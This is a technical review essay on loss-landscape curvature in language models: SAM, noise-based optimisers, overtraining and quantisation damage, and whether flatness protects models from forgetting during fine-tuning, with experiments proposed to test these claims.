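If c is 1 and s is 0.1, the value is 10. If s drops to 0.01, the value rises to 100 even though the curvature hasn't changed. A mixture that is mostly mathematics may score high partly because its updates do little to improve predictions on general text. This makes the measure weaker evidence that curvature causes forgetting, though it hardly matters to a developer choosing a learning rate.

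The measure also helps explain why GSM8K and MMLU scores were best at opposite settings in the training runs. Kalra and colleagues define the pretrained basin by the loss on pretraining text. GSM8K scores rose most when the learning rate was high enough to take the model out of this basin, while MMLU scores held up best inside it, probably because GSM8K tests a skill that the new mathematical text teaches and MMLU draws on broad knowledge from pretraining. Staying in the basin protected that knowledge but limited how much the model could learn.

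Springer and colleagues tried to measure the curvature that matters for safety. Their Overlap Score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights after fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix computed from safe answers. To make the calculation feasible, they use random projection to compress each weight matrix into 4,096 numbers.

They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets. When they updated all the weights, the Overlap Score was higher for harmful data, bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for three benign datasets. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking Alpaca examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these raised the larger model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its Overlap Score was not clearly higher than for the benign sets. A warning would be most useful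 in cases like this, where nothing in the text itself looks dangerous.

The score also failed to track harmfulness under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The score depends on how far the weights moved as well as on their direction, because it isn't divided by the squared distance. A long update can therefore score higher than a short one in the same direction.

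To settle the question, researchers would have to measure curvature before fine-tuning, along the directions the weights will move. They could estimate a direction from a short trial run, measure the curvature of the original loss along it, and predict how much the model will forget after moving a given distance. They would then fine-tune the model and compare the result with the prediction, across many models and datasets. They would also have to measure the curvature again during fine-tuning, in case the direction changes.

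The comparison should include predictions based only on how far the weights move, and predictions based on the model's tolerance to random noise. If curvature along the update predicts forgetting better than both, it helps explain why a model's abilities survive fine-tuning. If distance alone predicts forgetting just as well, the direction matters less than these experiments suggest.

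## Does flattening a model on purpose make it more durable?

Flat models might forget less for some reason other than their flatness. For example, stopping training early could make a model both flatter and easier to adapt, and flattening a fully trained model would then achieve nothing. Researchers can test this by training models with methods that should lower curvature, keeping the rest of the recipe the same, and then fine-tuning them. This is better evidence than a correlation among existing models, because the researcher decides which models are flatter. It still doesn't prove that curvature is the cause, since a method that lowers curvature usually changes other things too.

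### Flatter pretraining reduces forgetting

Watts and colleagues carried out more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs of this kind. Their models had 20 million, 60 million or 150 million weights, followed the design of the open OLMo models, and trained on between 4 billion and 192 billion tokens of web text. The baseline was AdamW, at the learning rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. They compared it with three methods that should produce flatter models:

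- SAM, which here computes each gradient after moving the weights uphill by a distance of 0.05.
- A higher peak learning rate, which should keep the weights out of the sharpest regions because training is unstable there.
- A shorter annealing period. Annealing is the last part of training, when the learning rate falls, so shortening it keeps the rate high for longer.

The fine-tuning data were code (StarCoder), mathematics (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions (Tülu-3) and music (MusicPile). A model can forget little because it has learned little, so the researchers fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared models that had reached the same loss on the new data.

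For the 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens, further training on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after AdamW and 0.1 after SAM, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. The typical probability of the right token fell by 39% after AdamW and 10% after SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting at the other model sizes and on the other datasets. The gains were largest for StarCoder and MusicPile and smallest for Tülu-3, perhaps because Tülu-3 is the most like web text.

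SAM's models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so SAM might merely train more slowly and work like early stopping. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. SAM's models still forgot less, so slower training can't be the whole explanation. The advantage also grew with longer pretraining, as AdamW's models became more sensitive.

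The simpler methods also helped. With a cosine schedule, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the best 60-million-weight base model, but forgetting kept falling as the rate rose to 0.003, the highest tested. Annealing over 20% of training gave the best base model, while annealing over 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best results after fine-tuning. A developer who chose these settings by pretraining loss alone would therefore get a model that forgets more than necessary.

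Models pretrained with SAM also did better than models pretrained with AdamW when both were fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, the penalty that holds important weights near their old values.

### The test on a larger model

Using SAM throughout pretraining roughly doubles the computation. Watts and colleagues found that they could keep much of the benefit by using it only during annealing, which made up 10% of training, and that this added only about 10% to the computation. That made it practical to try SAM on OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights and had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

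They continued training it on another 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two versions averaged 43.2 and 42.9 on ten standard tests. They then fine-tuned both and measured how far the average fell, again comparing versions with the same loss on the new data. SAM reduced the fall by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, another set of mathematics problems, by 22% after StackMathQA and by 35% after Tülu-3.

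The paper contradicts itself about MusicPile. The results section describes SAM's version as more robust on all four datasets, but the conclusion says that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The text gives percentages only for the other three datasets, so the conclusion is probably right. If so, the large model differs from the small ones, for which MusicPile showed one of the largest gains and Tülu-3 the smallest. The forgetting measures also differ (pretraining loss for the small models, test scores for the large one), but it is still hard to predict which fine-tuning data SAM will help with.

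They also tested 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values so that it takes up only 4 bits. The software rescales those values for each small group of weights, and the rounding moves almost every weight a little.

| Score | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tests, before quantisation | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| All ten tests, after | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K, before | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, after | 21.6 | 35.2 |
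| Average of the other nine, before | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| Average of the other nine, after | 40.8 | 41.2 |

Watts and colleagues measure both falls from a score of 43.2, which slightly favours AdamW. The score falls by 4.3 points with AdamW and 2.6 with SAM, or 40% less. But GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the quantised models, and on the other nine tests SAM reduces the fall by only about 17%. The researchers ran each optimiser only once at this size, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between runs.

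### Does lower curvature explain the improvement?

Watts and colleagues chose these methods because, under the quadratic approximation, forgetting is proportional to the curvature along the fine-tuning direction. If this relationship explains SAM's benefit, the approximation should predict forgetting reasonably well, and SAM should lower that curvature. They tested both claims on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on StarCoder.

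For each run, they computed the prediction from the actual change in the weights and compared it with the measured loss. The prediction was usually too high. It was close for small fine-tuning learning rates and short pretraining, but much too high for large fine-tuning learning rates and for AdamW models with long pretraining. It was more accurate for SAM than for AdamW.

A loss that curves less as the weights move away from their trained values would produce this kind of error. For example, L = √(1 + x²) − 1 has a curvature of 1 at x = 0. The quadratic approximation around that point gives a rise of 0.005 at x = 0.1, which is almost exact, but 4.5 at x = 3, where the true rise is 2.2.

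Watts and colleagues treat the prediction as a rough upper limit on forgetting, so lowering it should limit the damage. That limit is a pattern in their data rather than a theorem, and other losses can rise faster than the quadratic predicts. The prediction is also least accurate for the AdamW models with the longest pretraining, the ones SAM improves on most, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 80% reduction comes from lower curvature.

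The measurements supported the second claim. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower for models trained with SAM than for those trained with AdamW, and it rose more slowly as pretraining continued. Higher peak learning rates also lowered this curvature. Watts and colleagues infer that SAM's models forget less because they are flatter along the update, not because fine-tuning moves them a shorter distance. But lower curvature doesn't rule out a shorter distance.

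Another difficulty is that the fine-tuning direction depends on the base model, as Watts and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models have identical Hessians, with an eigenvalue of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If fine-tuning moves the first model equally along both directions, the curvature along its update is 50.5. If it moves the second model only along the direction with eigenvalue 1, the curvature is 1. The second model would look about fifty times flatter, even though only the updates differ.

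SAM might make the loss landscape flatter, or it might change the model's internal features so that fine-tuning avoids the sharp directions. Either could protect the model, but only the first fits the claim that flatness makes a model durable.

### Training with noise in the weights

Chen and colleagues tried a more direct way to widen the basin. Their GO optimiser adds fresh random noise to the weights at every step, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes one gradient computation per step, while SAM takes two.

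Under the quadratic approximation, using GO with σ = 0.01 amounts to adding a penalty of about 0.00005 times the trace of the Hessian. GO lowers the average loss over random directions, whereas at each step SAM looks for a direction in which the loss rises sharply.

Their comparison of AdamW and dropout in 127-million-weight models also included GO, SAM and a stronger form of dropout. The table shows the loss on the pretraining text after adding noise, and after fine-tuning on code or C4 at two distances from the pretrained weights.

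| Pretraining method | No change | Noise, σ = 0.035 | Code, 0.56 | Code, 3.9 | C4, 0.56 | C4, 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 3.59 | 8.07 | 3.51 | 8.53 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 6.62 | 3.20 | 8.21 | 3.23 | 8.64 |
| SAM, ρ = 1.0 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.11 | 5.55 | 3.10 | 8.26 |
| Strong dropout | 3.23 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 7.87 | 3.40 | 7.60 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.17 | 5.18 | 3.15 | 6.69 |

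Chen and colleagues conclude that GO prevents forgetting better than SAM, but this depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. At a distance of 0.56, fine-tuning on code raises the loss by 0.03 for the stronger version of SAM and 0.06 for GO. GO does better only beyond a distance of between 1.7 and 2.8, depending on the dataset. At 3.9, every model in the table gives the right token a typical probability below 1%, compared with 4% to 5% before fine-tuning. A developer would reject all of these models, so the result at 0.56 matters more in practice.

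The strong dropout results again show that a model can tolerate noise well and still be prone to forgetting. The model trained with strong dropout withstands noise much better than the one trained with the stronger version of SAM, but it forgets several times as much at a distance of 0.56.

These comparisons hold the distance fixed, not the amount learned, so a model could do better in them but still need to move further to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues report that GO's model learned from Alpaca about as quickly as AdamW's. After a longer pretraining run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the pretraining loss by 0.40 for GO's model and 0.55 for AdamW's.

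In their table for Alpaca at fixed distances, AdamW instead forgets less than GO over the first half of the range. But AdamW's losses in that table nearly match, point by point, its losses under random noise at distances 100 times as long, so this looks more like a copying error than a real result.

### Quantisation damage and the learning rate

*Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) had already linked flatness to compression, arguing that models trained with SAM are easier to compress. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping studied rounding damage in open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, and in their own models with 160 million weights.

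SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant learning rate for about ten trillion tokens. During this phase, the damage from 4-bit quantisation rose early on and then changed little, but it climbed sharply once the learning rate began to fall. This timing suggests that the falling learning rate makes models fragile, but the pretraining loss and the weights also change as it falls, so we can't identify the cause from the timing alone.

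Their own training runs are better evidence. Higher peak learning rates led to less quantisation damage, even when the models had similar losses before rounding. The models trained at higher rates also had Hessians with lower traces and maximum eigenvalues, which agrees with what Watts and colleagues found for fine-tuning.

Rounding moved the weights further in the models trained at higher learning rates, but damaged those models less. This makes curvature a more plausible explanation, because if damage depended only on how far the weights moved, those models would have been damaged more.

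The models trained at higher learning rates suffered less damage from rounding, and the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised can't fully explain why. If a higher rate only made the weights larger, without changing the outputs, the larger rounding errors and the lower curvature would cancel out and the damage would stay the same.

Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent checkpoints. At full precision, the averaged model did worse than models whose learning rate had decayed, but after rounding to 3 bits it had a lower loss than any of them. They suggest that averaging finds a flatter region of the loss, but they present the link between curvature and quantisation damage as a hypothesis.

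Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a similar pattern for fine-tuning. In SmolLM3, both sharpness and forgetting jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. They estimated sharpness by how much the model's predictions changed under random noise, because computing eigenvalues would have taken too much compute. They say their evidence is correlational, so they cannot claim causality.

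Their experiments also suggest that sharpness may cause forgetting in a way the quadratic formula leaves out. Models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had larger changes in their internal features and lost more general ability, even when they reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning later, sharper checkpoints had much the same effect as raising the learning rate. Sharpness may therefore influence which solution fine-tuning finds, as well as how much damage a given change in the weights does. If so, a developer could offset some of the effect by lowering the fine-tuning learning rate.

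Some researchers propose avoiding the problem by never lowering the learning rate during pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for this using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

### Does SAM really flatten the model?

SAM can make image classifiers sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that in some networks it improved accuracy but raised the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, two measures that increase with sharpness. By contrast, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that SAM leads to flatter minima, and that using it for only the last few passes through the data finds minima just as flat as using it throughout.

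Part of the disagreement may come from how certain the models are. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An image classifier that sees the same pictures many times can become almost certain of the answers, which makes it look flat. If SAM prevents this, the classifier will look sharper. A language model can rarely be that certain of the next token, so this effect should be weaker.

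In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) measured the Hessian of language models directly. The table gives their results for a model with 24 million weights, not counting its embeddings.

| Training method | Loss on unseen text | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
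| SAM, with its uphill step rescaled as in Adam | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM, with the same rescaling | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM did flatten the model, cutting the largest eigenvalue by about three quarters and the trace by about a third, but its loss got slightly worse. Singh and colleagues trace this to the way SAM lowers the curvature. For a small ρ, the gradient it uses is approximately

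g + ρHg/‖g‖

The second term pushes the weights towards regions where the slope is smaller. The Hessian in that term has two parts. The Gauss–Newton part depends on how the loss responds to the logits, and the other part depends on how the logits curve as the weights change. The two parts contributed about equally for most of training in image models, but in language models the Gauss–Newton part dominated and often worked against the other.

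A model can shrink the Gauss–Newton part by becoming more confident, whether or not it is right. Singh and colleagues call this "spurious" flattening. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, drops the part of the update that acts through the logits. With rescaling, it gave the lowest loss and the lowest trace in the table, though not the lowest largest eigenvalue. Singh and colleagues didn't study forgetting in detail, but fine-tuning these four models would take little compute and would show whether the trace or the largest eigenvalue predicts it better.

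If SAM makes a language model more confident, the wider gap between its top token and the runner-up could itself explain some of the model's durability. But greater confidence doesn't always keep the loss from rising, because a confident mistake adds more to the loss than a less confident one.

SAM may also favour certain features. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied small two-layer networks that had to learn a simple rule from examples. In one design, some of the flattest possible solutions had memorised the examples and failed on new ones, while others had learned the rule. SAM found solutions that had learned the rule, so flatness alone couldn't explain its success. Another design also had equally flat good and bad solutions, but there SAM failed to generalise.

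These side effects weaken the case that low curvature makes SAM's models durable. But higher learning rates, weight averaging and training with noise also reduce damage from later changes to the weights, and their side effects are probably different. All four methods may lower curvature. They may also all favour weights surrounded by others that work well, which could protect a model at distances where the curvature at the trained weights no longer predicts the loss.

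### An experiment that would isolate curvature

The two versions of OLMo-2-1B would be a good place to start because they came from the same checkpoint. A researcher could fine-tune each version on code, record the two changes in the weights, rescale them to the same length, and add each change to each version. If the SAM version loses less ability under both changes, its landscape is more tolerant of changes to the weights. If the SAM version's change does less harm to both models, SAM helps by altering the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights.

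This swap wouldn't separate curvature from confidence or other properties of the SAM version. To do that, the researcher could continue pretraining several copies of one checkpoint with a penalty on curvature. The penalty would flatten one copy along the directions that fine-tuning on code usually takes, another along the directions typical of fine-tuning on music, and a third along random directions. The copies would need to match in pretraining loss, weight size and confidence.

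The researcher would then fine-tune each copy on code and, separately, on music, and compare runs that learn the new data equally well. If curvature is the cause, the copy flattened for code should forget less after learning code but get little protection when it learns music, and the reverse should hold for the copy flattened for music. A stronger penalty should also reduce forgetting more. If each copy is equally protected against both kinds of fine-tuning, the protection probably comes from something other than curvature in the chosen directions.

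## Does longer training widen the stable region or sharpen it?

A common rule puts the best use of a fixed compute budget at about 20 pretraining tokens per weight, but developers often train small models on far more, because they are cheaper to run than large ones. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The extra tokens make a model more capable, and if they also widen the region in which its weights can change without much harm, they make it more durable too. Fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights could undo the gains if long training sharpens that region instead.

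Chen and colleagues report that the basin widened gradually throughout the pretraining of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. The model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, or 160 per weight. The researchers attribute the widening to the noise in small-batch gradients, which theoretical work suggests steers training towards flatter regions. They also suggest that overtraining could be useful, since the basin may keep widening after the loss has nearly stopped falling. They don't report fine-tuning earlier and later checkpoints to check this.

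Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. (This is a different paper from Springer, Lee and colleagues' work on alignment collapse.) Chen and colleagues cite the overtraining paper and say their work complements it, but they don't discuss the conflict.

### More pretraining, more damage

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned publicly released checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations used to teach models to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of instruction-following and about 2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its performance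 was similar to that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

They call this "catastrophic overtraining", and in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. When they instead trained the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on images but made it forget more of its other abilities. They did not see catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

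Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confounding factor in the OLMo-1B result. All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates as well as on more text. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, using a separate schedule for each model that lowered its learning rate to zero by the end of training.

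They then added random noise to the weights. They scaled the noise for each weight to the spread of the distribution from which its initial value was drawn, so the size of the noise did not depend on how long the model had trained. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens.

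Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same trend. A developer would normally adjust the rate, so Springer and colleagues also chose the best one for each new task. On four of six datasets, longer pretraining eventually left the fine-tuned model worse at predicting web text. On two of the six, it eventually made the model worse at the new task. A lower learning rate could reduce the forgetting, but sometimes only by making the model learn less.

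### Why the curve is U-shaped

As pretraining continues, the base model becomes more sensitive to noise, but it also improves. Early on, it improves faster than the damage from noise grows, so perplexity after adding noise falls. Later, the damage grows faster than the base model improves, so perplexity after adding noise rises. The rise begins earlier when more noise is added.

Springer and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple network with two linear layers. The network learns features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the network now uses that feature, so noise in the weights disturbs it, and this adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the two layers are balanced in size, the net change is

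(2dγ² − σ)σ

A feature is worth learning only if it is stronger than 2dγ². The table applies this threshold to four features with strengths 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The table leaves out a constant that the noise adds regardless of how much the network has learned.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise, 2dγ² = 0.15 | Loss with noise, 2dγ² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.328 | 1.328 | 1.328 |
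| 1 | 0.328 | 0.478 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.303 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.278 | 0.541 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.563 |

Without noise, the loss falls at every step. With the weaker noise, the loss is lowest after three features, and with the stronger noise, after two. The damage from the noise grows with every feature, including the ones worth learning. This agrees with the sceptics' view that a model can become sharper because it has learned more, although a linear network is a very rough model of a transformer.

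### Sharpness in OLMo-2

The longest training run in this literature also shows sharpening. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. This measure is based on how large the optimiser's next step can be before the loss rises. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose for the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and through a further stage of 50 billion tokens on selected text.

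The learning rate was falling for most of that time. OLMo-2's schedule would have lowered it to a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens, but pretraining stopped at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19% of the peak. The 2/η limit on stable curvature therefore rose about fivefold. The rate fell to zero in the next stage, which raised the limit further.

Kalra and colleagues expected sharpness to depend on the learning rate, as it had in their smaller models. In those models, sharpness fell while the rate was rising, stayed roughly level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate came down. The OLMo-2 result therefore shows that sharpness rises in an ordinary large training run, but not that the additional text causes the rise.

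### Batch size and the width of the basin

Zhou and colleagues trained models with 93 million and 170 million weights, keeping the learning rate constant after its initial rise. They found that both models moved from sharp regions to flatter ones early in training. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian jumped after the first update and then fell steeply, and the loss along a fixed random direction became less steep. They found the same early fall in models of up to 530 million weights and with other optimisers.

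The 170-million-weight model was trained for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Later in training, the basin kept widening with small batches but became deeper with large ones, meaning that the loss at the trained weights was lower.

Their explanation is that noisy gradients make it hard for the weights to stay in a narrow basin. In their theory, training tends to settle where this quantity is lowest:

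loss at the minimum + (τ/2) log det H

Here log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it is smaller in a flatter basin. The noise level, τ, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose basin A has a loss 0.01 lower than basin B, but its log det H is 100 higher. The weights are then more likely to end up in B, the flatter basin, when τ is above 0.0002, and in A when τ is below that.

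The theory predicts that dividing the learning rate by 16 should have about the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16. Zhou and colleagues tried both and got nearly identical loss curves. That supports the prediction about the loss, but they don't report whether the two changes had the same effect on the basin's width.

Their comparison of batch sizes has another weakness. Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so the largest-batch model was trained on about 160 billion tokens and the smallest-batch model on about 10 billion. The large-batch basin could be narrower because larger batches have less noise or because the model was trained on 16 times as much text. The second explanation would agree with Springer and colleagues.

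### The river valley

A popular picture of pretraining helps connect these results. Zhou and colleagues credit it to *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), by Wen, Li and colleagues. In this picture, the loss landscape is like a valley with steep sides and a river that runs gently downhill along the bottom. The sides are the directions with high curvature, and the river is a direction with very little.

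At a high learning rate, the weights move quickly along the river but bounce between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss higher than it would be on the river itself. When the learning rate falls, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops quickly, though the weights had already made most of their progress along the river.

Whether the model gets sharper depends on whether the valley narrows downstream. Suppose it does, and the loss is ½λ(y)x² − sy, where x is the position across the valley, y is the distance downstream, λ is the curvature across the valley and s is the slope of the river. At the current point λ is 100, and it rises by 1 for each unit of y. The slope pushes the weights downstream with strength s. Bouncing across the valley pushes them back upstream with a strength of half the average of x², because the loss at a given x is higher where the valley is narrower.

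If the gradient noise across the valley has a standard deviation of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the average of x² is 0.0001, so the upstream push is 0.00005. This is larger than the river slope of 0.00004, so the weights drift upstream towards flatter ground. If the learning rate falls to 0.001, the push drops to about 0.000003, which is smaller than the slope, and the weights move downstream into the narrower part.

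In this example, longer training on the same landscape widens the stable region at a high learning rate and sharpens it at a low one. Larger batches reduce the noise, as a low learning rate does, so they would also let the weights move into the narrow part of the valley. This fits the findings of Zhou and colleagues and of Kalra and colleagues, but neither group measured whether the valley narrows.

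### Comparing the experiments

The four studies differ in several ways that could explain why they disagree.

| | Chen and colleagues | Springer and colleagues (own models) | Kalra and colleagues (OLMo-2) | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 127 million | 15 million to 90 million | 7 billion | 93 million and 170 million |
| Tokens per weight | up to about 160 | about 130 to 4,300 for the 30-million model | up to about 570 | 50 to 1,000 |
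| Learning rate when measured | not stated | zero | falling | constant |
| Change to the weights | equal noise on all weights | noise scaled to the initial weights | optimiser's next update | a random direction, and the steepest ones early on |
| Effect of longer training | wider | more sensitive | sharper after an early fall | flatter early, then depends on batch size |

**Task score or perplexity.** Chen and colleagues argue that basins with flat floors appear in task scores, while the loss changes smoothly. With longer training, a model could become more durable by one of these measures and less durable by the other. Suppose an early checkpoint gives the correct one of two tokens a logit 1 higher than the other, and noise in the weights shifts this margin with a standard deviation of 0.5. A later checkpoint has a margin of 3, but the same noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 1.2.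 Under this noise, the early checkpoint picks the wrong token 2.3% of the time and the later one 0.6%. But the noise raises the average loss by about 0.02 in the early checkpoint and 0.04 in the later one.

This can't be the full explanation, because Zhou and colleagues measured the loss and still saw widening. It may not apply to Chen and colleagues either, since they don't name the score when they describe their widening basin, and their other noise results for the same models use the loss. Springer and colleagues used perplexity instead of the loss, but that doesn't matter here. With longer training, the perplexity before adding noise fell while the rise in perplexity from the noise grew, so the rise in the loss must have grown too.

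A more promising explanation is the difference between the loss after a change and the rise in the loss. On the left side of the U, a longer-trained model has a lower loss after the noise even though the noise raises its loss more. If we define the basin as the region where the loss is below, say, 4, that region can grow while its curvature increases. Zhou and colleagues plot the loss itself, so this could explain some of the widening in their plots, but it could not explain the early fall in their largest eigenvalues.

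If a model's weights double in size during training, noise of a fixed size becomes half as large relative to them, which could make a basin look wider. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Springer and colleagues adjusted the noise as the weights grew, so this effect alone doesn't explain why they got opposite results. They did distribute the noise differently over the layers. Weights that all start at the same constant, as those in normalisation layers often do, would get no noise under Springer and colleagues' method because they have no initial spread. Nobody has tested whether this matters.

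Curvature can rise in the steepest direction while falling on average. Suppose one eigenvalue rises from 100 to 200 while a million others fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, drops from 1,100 to 700, so random noise does less damage even though the largest eigenvalue has doubled. This could reconcile the rising sharpness in OLMo-2 with a basin that widens under random noise. It can't explain why Chen and colleagues disagree with Springer and colleagues, because both groups used random noise.

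**Whether the learning rate was constant or falling** is the possible explanation with the best experimental support. In Kalra and colleagues' smaller models, as in the rounding tests on SmolLM3, the late rise came when the rate fell. This could explain why Kalra and colleagues saw general sharpening late in training and Zhou and colleagues did not.

It might also explain the result of Chen and colleagues, who used the hyperparameters of NanoGPT, a public training program. By default, NanoGPT lowers the learning rate over 600,000 steps, so a run of 40,000 steps with that setting would end with the rate still within about 1% of its peak. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't say whether they shortened the schedule.

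A falling learning rate can't fully explain what Springer and colleagues found, because the learning rate ended at zero for all of their models, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive. Lowering the rate may allow a model to become sharp, while the amount of training determines how sharp it gets. Watts and colleagues also found that curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with longer pretraining, though more slowly with SAM.

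**Stage of training and tokens per weight.** Zhou and colleagues saw sharpness fall early in training, as did Kalra and colleagues. If the widening that Chen and colleagues saw was also mostly early, it wouldn't conflict with later sharpening. Their run ended at about 160 tokens per weight, close to where the shortest runs of the 30-million-weight model began, so the two experiments hardly overlap.

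The OLMo results fit this explanation too. Longer training began to harm OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while OLMo-7B had reached only about 430 at 3 trillion tokens. If the harm depends on this ratio, OLMo-7B would not reach the same point until about 17 trillion tokens. But larger models may just be more durable, and two models are too few to tell. Zhou and colleagues also saw basins widen late in training with small batches, so the change from widening to sharpening may not happen at a fixed number of tokens.

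### A run that would settle it

A researcher could take the 127-million-weight model and train it at a constant learning rate with small batches, up to about 3,000 tokens per weight, or 380 billion tokens. They would save several checkpoints before 160 tokens per weight and several after.

They would briefly train two further copies from each checkpoint on the same number of tokens, one with its learning rate divided by 16 and the other with its batch size multiplied by 16. Both changes reduce the noise level in Zhou and colleagues' theory by the same factor, but only the lower learning rate raises the 2/η limit. If both copies become equally sharp, gradient noise had probably kept the model flat. If only the copy with the lower learning rate becomes sharp, the limit is the better explanation.

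For each checkpoint and copy, the researcher would then measure the largest eigenvalue, the trace, critical sharpness, and how noise affects both the loss and the accuracy of next-token predictions. They would use noise of a fixed size, noise scaled to the initial weights and noise scaled to the current weights, and record both the rise in the loss and its final value.

| Result as training gets longer | Explanation it would support |
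|---|---|
| Checkpoints from the main run get flatter, but copies with a lower learning rate get sharper | Falling learning rate |
| Accuracy withstands more noise, but the same noise raises the loss more | Choice of score |
| The loss after noise falls, but the rise caused by the noise grows | Improvement of the base model hides its growing sensitivity |
| Tolerance grows for noise of a fixed size but not for noise scaled to the current weights | Growth of the weights |
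| The trace falls while the largest eigenvalue rises | Random or steep directions |
| All measures first fall and then rise, even at a constant learning rate | Stage of training |

More than one of these could happen at once. Repeating the run with a 30-million-weight model would show whether any turning point comes at the same number of tokens per weight or the same total number of tokens.

Finally, the researcher would fine-tune each checkpoint and copy on code until they all reached the same loss on code, then measure how much each had forgotten. If models pretrained for longer forget more even though they tolerate more random noise, both groups' measurements could be right, but a wider basin would not be a reason to train for longer.

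## Does tolerance to weight changes carry over to changed inputs?

Most people who use a language model change its prompt, not its weights, and small changes of wording can greatly affect its performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 percentage points more with its best. Rewording can also change which of two models scores higher. Every model tested for *Brittlebench* (2026) was sensitive to changes in the prompt. When the researchers altered words or added context, the performance of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, fell about as much as that of open models.

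The Hessian covers only changes to the weights, so a flat region would protect a model against reworded prompts only if changing the prompt were in some way like changing the weights. If flat regions did protect against both, developers could tackle both problems by flattening the loss around the model.

### Rewriting a change of input as a change of weights

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 2. Raising the input from 3 to 3.3 raises the output from 6 to 6.6. Raising the weight to 2.2 and keeping the input at 3 has the same effect. So if a 10% change in the weight hardly affects the loss, a 10% change in the input hardly affects it either.

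This also works for a layer with many inputs and outputs. If the layer computes Wx and the input changes by δ, the output changes by Wδ. Adding the matrix Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W while keeping x fixed changes the output by exactly the same amount.

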